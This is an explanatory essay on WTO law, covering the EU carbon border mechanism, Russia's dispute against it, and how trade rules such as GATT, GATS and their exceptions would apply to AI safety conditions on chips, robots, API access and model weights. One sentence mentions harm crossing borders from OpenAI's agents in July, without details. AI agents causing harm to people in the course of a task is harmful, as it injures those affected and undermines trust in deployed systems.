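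Academic critics often object that the EU gives credit for carbon prices paid abroad but not for what a producer spends to comply with an emission limit or a ban on old technology. According to Boute, the trade lawyers Espa and Holzer argue that such a producer may pay twice, once to comply at home and again at the EU's border. Critics also compare the EU to the United States in *US–Shrimp*, because the EU rewards other countries for copying its policy.

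Boute replies that CBAM does recognise regulation indirectly, because a cleaner mill's customers need fewer certificates.

An invented example shows the limits of this answer. Suppose a government orders a steel mill to install equipment that cuts its emissions from 3 tonnes to 2 tonnes per tonne of steel. Certificates and allowances each cost €80 per tonne of emissions, and free allocation has ended. The table gives the cost per tonne of steel.

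| Producer | Equipment | Certificates or allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign mill, cheap equipment | €60 | €160 | €220 |
| Foreign mill, expensive equipment | €100 | €160 | €260 |
| German mill without the equipment | €0 | €240 | €240 |

If the equipment costs €60, the foreign mill has no complaint. A German mill would install it too, since it saves €80 in allowances, and would get no credit for the expense either. If the equipment costs €100, the foreign mill pays €20 more than a German mill that can keep polluting and buy allowances. The extra burden therefore arises only when a regulation requires cuts that cost more than the carbon price, which Boute accepts often happens.

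He still defends the EU's choice, because nobody has an accepted method for converting an emission limit into a carbon price. In *US–Gasoline*, by contrast, there were established techniques for checking foreign data. His argument is persuasive for a mill that can prove its actual emissions, but a mill that relies on a default value benefits from its country's strict rules only as far as they lower the national average.

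Boute agrees with the critics on fuel taxes. A tax on coal also makes polluting more expensive, yet CBAM gives no credit for it unless the government bases the tax on emissions. The OECD already converts such taxes into a carbon price for 71 countries, so the EU can't say that the task is too difficult. Boute would compare total carbon pricing in the EU and the exporting country, minus fossil fuel subsidies. If an Indian mill paid fuel taxes worth €15 per tonne of carbon dioxide and a German mill paid €10, the Indian mill's customer would get credit for the €5 difference. Exports from countries that subsidise coal might get less credit than they do now.

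### Russia's complaint

Russia began the first WTO case against CBAM in May 2025 by requesting consultations, which the EU refused. According to *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Russia is challenging the method for calculating emissions, the default values, the verification requirements and the reporting duties of the trial period. In July 2026 the EU objected to Russia's request for a panel, the group of experts that first hears a case. A second request sets up a panel automatically, as dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) explains, and the WTO established one on 25 September.

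Russia also claims that free allocation is an illegal export subsidy. Garg explains that an EU industry qualifies as vulnerable to leakage if an indicator exceeds 0.2:

*indicator = trade intensity × emissions intensity*

Trade intensity is imports plus exports as a share of the European market, and emissions intensity is emissions relative to the value the industry adds. Suppose an industry's imports and exports each equal 12% of the market and its emissions intensity is 1. Multiplying the two intensities gives an indicator of 0.24, so the industry qualifies. Without its exports, the indicator would be 0.12 and it would not qualify. This lends some support to Russia's claim. The EU can reply that a company, such as a steelmaker, gets the same allowances whether it sells its products in the EU or exports them.

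Thailand and 17 other countries and economies reserved the right to take part as third parties in Russia's WTO dispute with the EU over the carbon border mechanism, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). Business Standard's *India reserves third-party rights in Russia-EU CBAM trade dispute in WTO* (2026) reports that India did so too.

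Russia's WTO case against CBAM may not settle whether the mechanism is lawful when applied to other countries. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) says in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) that the EU has effectively suspended its WTO obligations to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, to protect its essential security interests. If the panel accepted that defence and decided the case on it, CBAM would be lawful against Russia, but its application to India would remain untested.

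The United States is examining CBAM separately, as a possible trade barrier (Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026)).

### How the rules would apply to AI

The rules that apply to an AI safety condition depend on what crosses the border.

| What crosses the border | Main agreement | Rule most likely to cause trouble | Difficulty for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
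| Advanced chips | GATT | No restrictions on exports | The danger lies in what the buyer does, not in the chip |
| Robot containing a model | GATT | National treatment | Domestic robots must pass the same test |
| Bicycle frame designed with AI | GATT | National treatment | The frame is no different from any other |
| API access | Services agreement | National treatment, if the government has promised it | Old promises may cover new services |
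| Downloaded weights | Unsettled | Unsettled | Members disagree on whether a download is a good or a service |

A safety condition on an imported robot is the easiest to defend because the model inside could hurt someone in the importing country. A condition on how the developer trained the model is more like the US rule that shrimp imports be caught in ways that protect sea turtles, though harm during training can also cross borders, as happened with OpenAI's agents in July.

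API access is probably a service, which would put it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a less strict agreement than GATT. The most-favoured-nation rule applies to nearly all services, but national treatment applies only in sectors a government has listed, subject to any limits it has set. Most governments wrote their lists in the 1990s, when nobody sold access to AI models. The EU's list includes computer services such as data processing, and a complainant would argue that API access is one of them.

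That argument could well succeed. In a 2009 case over films, music and books, the Appellate Body ruled that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings also covered electronic distribution. Trager and colleagues, who proposed the certification scheme for countries, cite this case. They admit it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all, but assume it does.

### Are safety conditions lawful at first sight?

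A well-designed safety condition on AI trade is probably defensible under trade law, but the government may need to justify it. A licence requirement for chip exports, for example, is at first sight a forbidden restriction, and the government would have to prove that an exception applied. Trager and colleagues cite the exceptions for life, health and security to claim that import and export controls on AI are "prima facie" (at first sight) compatible with trade law. This is too generous, because a government needs an exception only if its measure otherwise breaks a rule.

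To use the exception for life and health, a government must show that its measure is necessary. Judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think it is safe to assume that protecting people from AI is important enough. They also expect controls based on agreed international standards to pass the test, if the controls work.

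International AI safety standards would help a government defend its trade conditions, because the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers technical rules for goods, relies heavily on international standards. But the organisation that would write them doesn't exist, so a government acting now would have to defend a standard of its own. It would also need evidence that the practices it requires reduce the danger.

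A scheme that certifies whole countries could be challenged on the ground that a less restrictive alternative exists. It would bar a careful developer's model, however safe, if the developer worked in an uncertified country, much as the United States once barred shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with the required turtle-protection device. The importing government could reduce this legal risk by letting such developers apply individually for approval. But the developers would then have to admit foreign inspectors, which the scheme was meant to avoid, and some of their governments would forbid it.

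The security exception covers any action that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as supplying a military, or a war or other emergency in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, and in 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States denies that judges can review such claims at all, and it took the same position when China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022.

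A government could plausibly cite security to keep chips from a laboratory that works for the Chinese army, but much less plausibly to make a Brazilian start-up test its chatbot. For general safety duties, it would do better to rely on the exception for protecting life and health, and to keep commercial aims out of the rule. The American H200 rule would be a poor model because it also protects supplies for American customers.

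### What a government would have to show

Above all, a government would need to apply an equal rule at home. When Antigua challenged a US ban on foreign betting sites, the United States said the ban was meant to protect public morals. The Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that a ban could be necessary for that purpose, but the United States still lost because one of its laws appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races online.

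The United States would have the same problem if it required Brazilian developers to accept safety inspections before buying advanced chips but let OpenAI buy the same chips without any. Brazil could ask why only foreign developers needed inspections, and Washington would have no good answer. The lack of a domestic rule would weaken its claim to be protecting life, show that it accepted a less restrictive alternative at home, and make the condition look like protection for American companies.

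The EU has a stronger case because its AI Act imposes the same safety duties on domestic and foreign developers. Only foreign developers must appoint a local representative, but the EU can argue that officials can already reach domestic ones.

The standard must also be objective. A government should publish it in advance, base it on what developers do rather than which country they come from, and keep it up to date. In 2024 a panel accepted that the EU could restrict biofuel made from palm oil because of the emissions from clearing land, but faulted the EU for failing to review its data in time. A threshold for training compute would go out of date faster than data on palm plantations.

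Finally, the government needs a fair way to recognise foreign rules as equivalent, which is harder for AI than for carbon. Boute can defend CBAM's narrow credit because a mill's emissions show what foreign regulation has achieved, whatever its form. No single measurement does this for AI, so officials would have to compare the rules directly. One country might license developers, while another requires them to buy insurance and accept the insurer's inspections.

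*US–Shrimp* suggests that officials should ask whether a foreign system is comparably effective, not whether it looks the same. They would have to publish their criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let the other government respond. Under GATS, a member that recognises one country's standards must also give other members an adequate chance to show that theirs deserve recognition, so the EU could not approve British oversight of AI and then refuse to examine India's.

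### Enforcement without an appeal court

The WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of judges. A group of 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples.

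A government that loses before a WTO panel can stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a court that has no judges. The United States did this in early 2026 after a panel reported on its tax credits in a dispute with China (SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). The EU, which campaigns to restore the court, did the same in September 2025 over duties on Indonesian biodiesel (Bahamas Trade Info's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025). If Russia won its case against CBAM, the EU could do so again unless the two sides agreed on another form of appeal.

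Some World Trade Organization members have set up a substitute for its Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. Under the substitute, arbitrators hear appeals between governments that have joined. The EU and China take part, but the United States does not. China could therefore get a final ruling on a European condition for AI models, but the United States could block a final ruling on its chip controls.

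Even a binding ruling can take a long time to have any effect. The EU lost a case to Indonesia over palm oil, and in March 2026 Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate. The EU sent the request to arbitration, and Indonesia may not retaliate while the arbitration is under way (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026*, 2026). The European Commission amended the disputed rules in April, but the European Parliament objected in July, so the amendments could not take effect as planned.

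An unlawful safety condition on AI could therefore stay in force for years, particularly if the United States imposed it. But the countries it hurt would have less reason to wait for a ruling before retaliating with tariffs or export controls.
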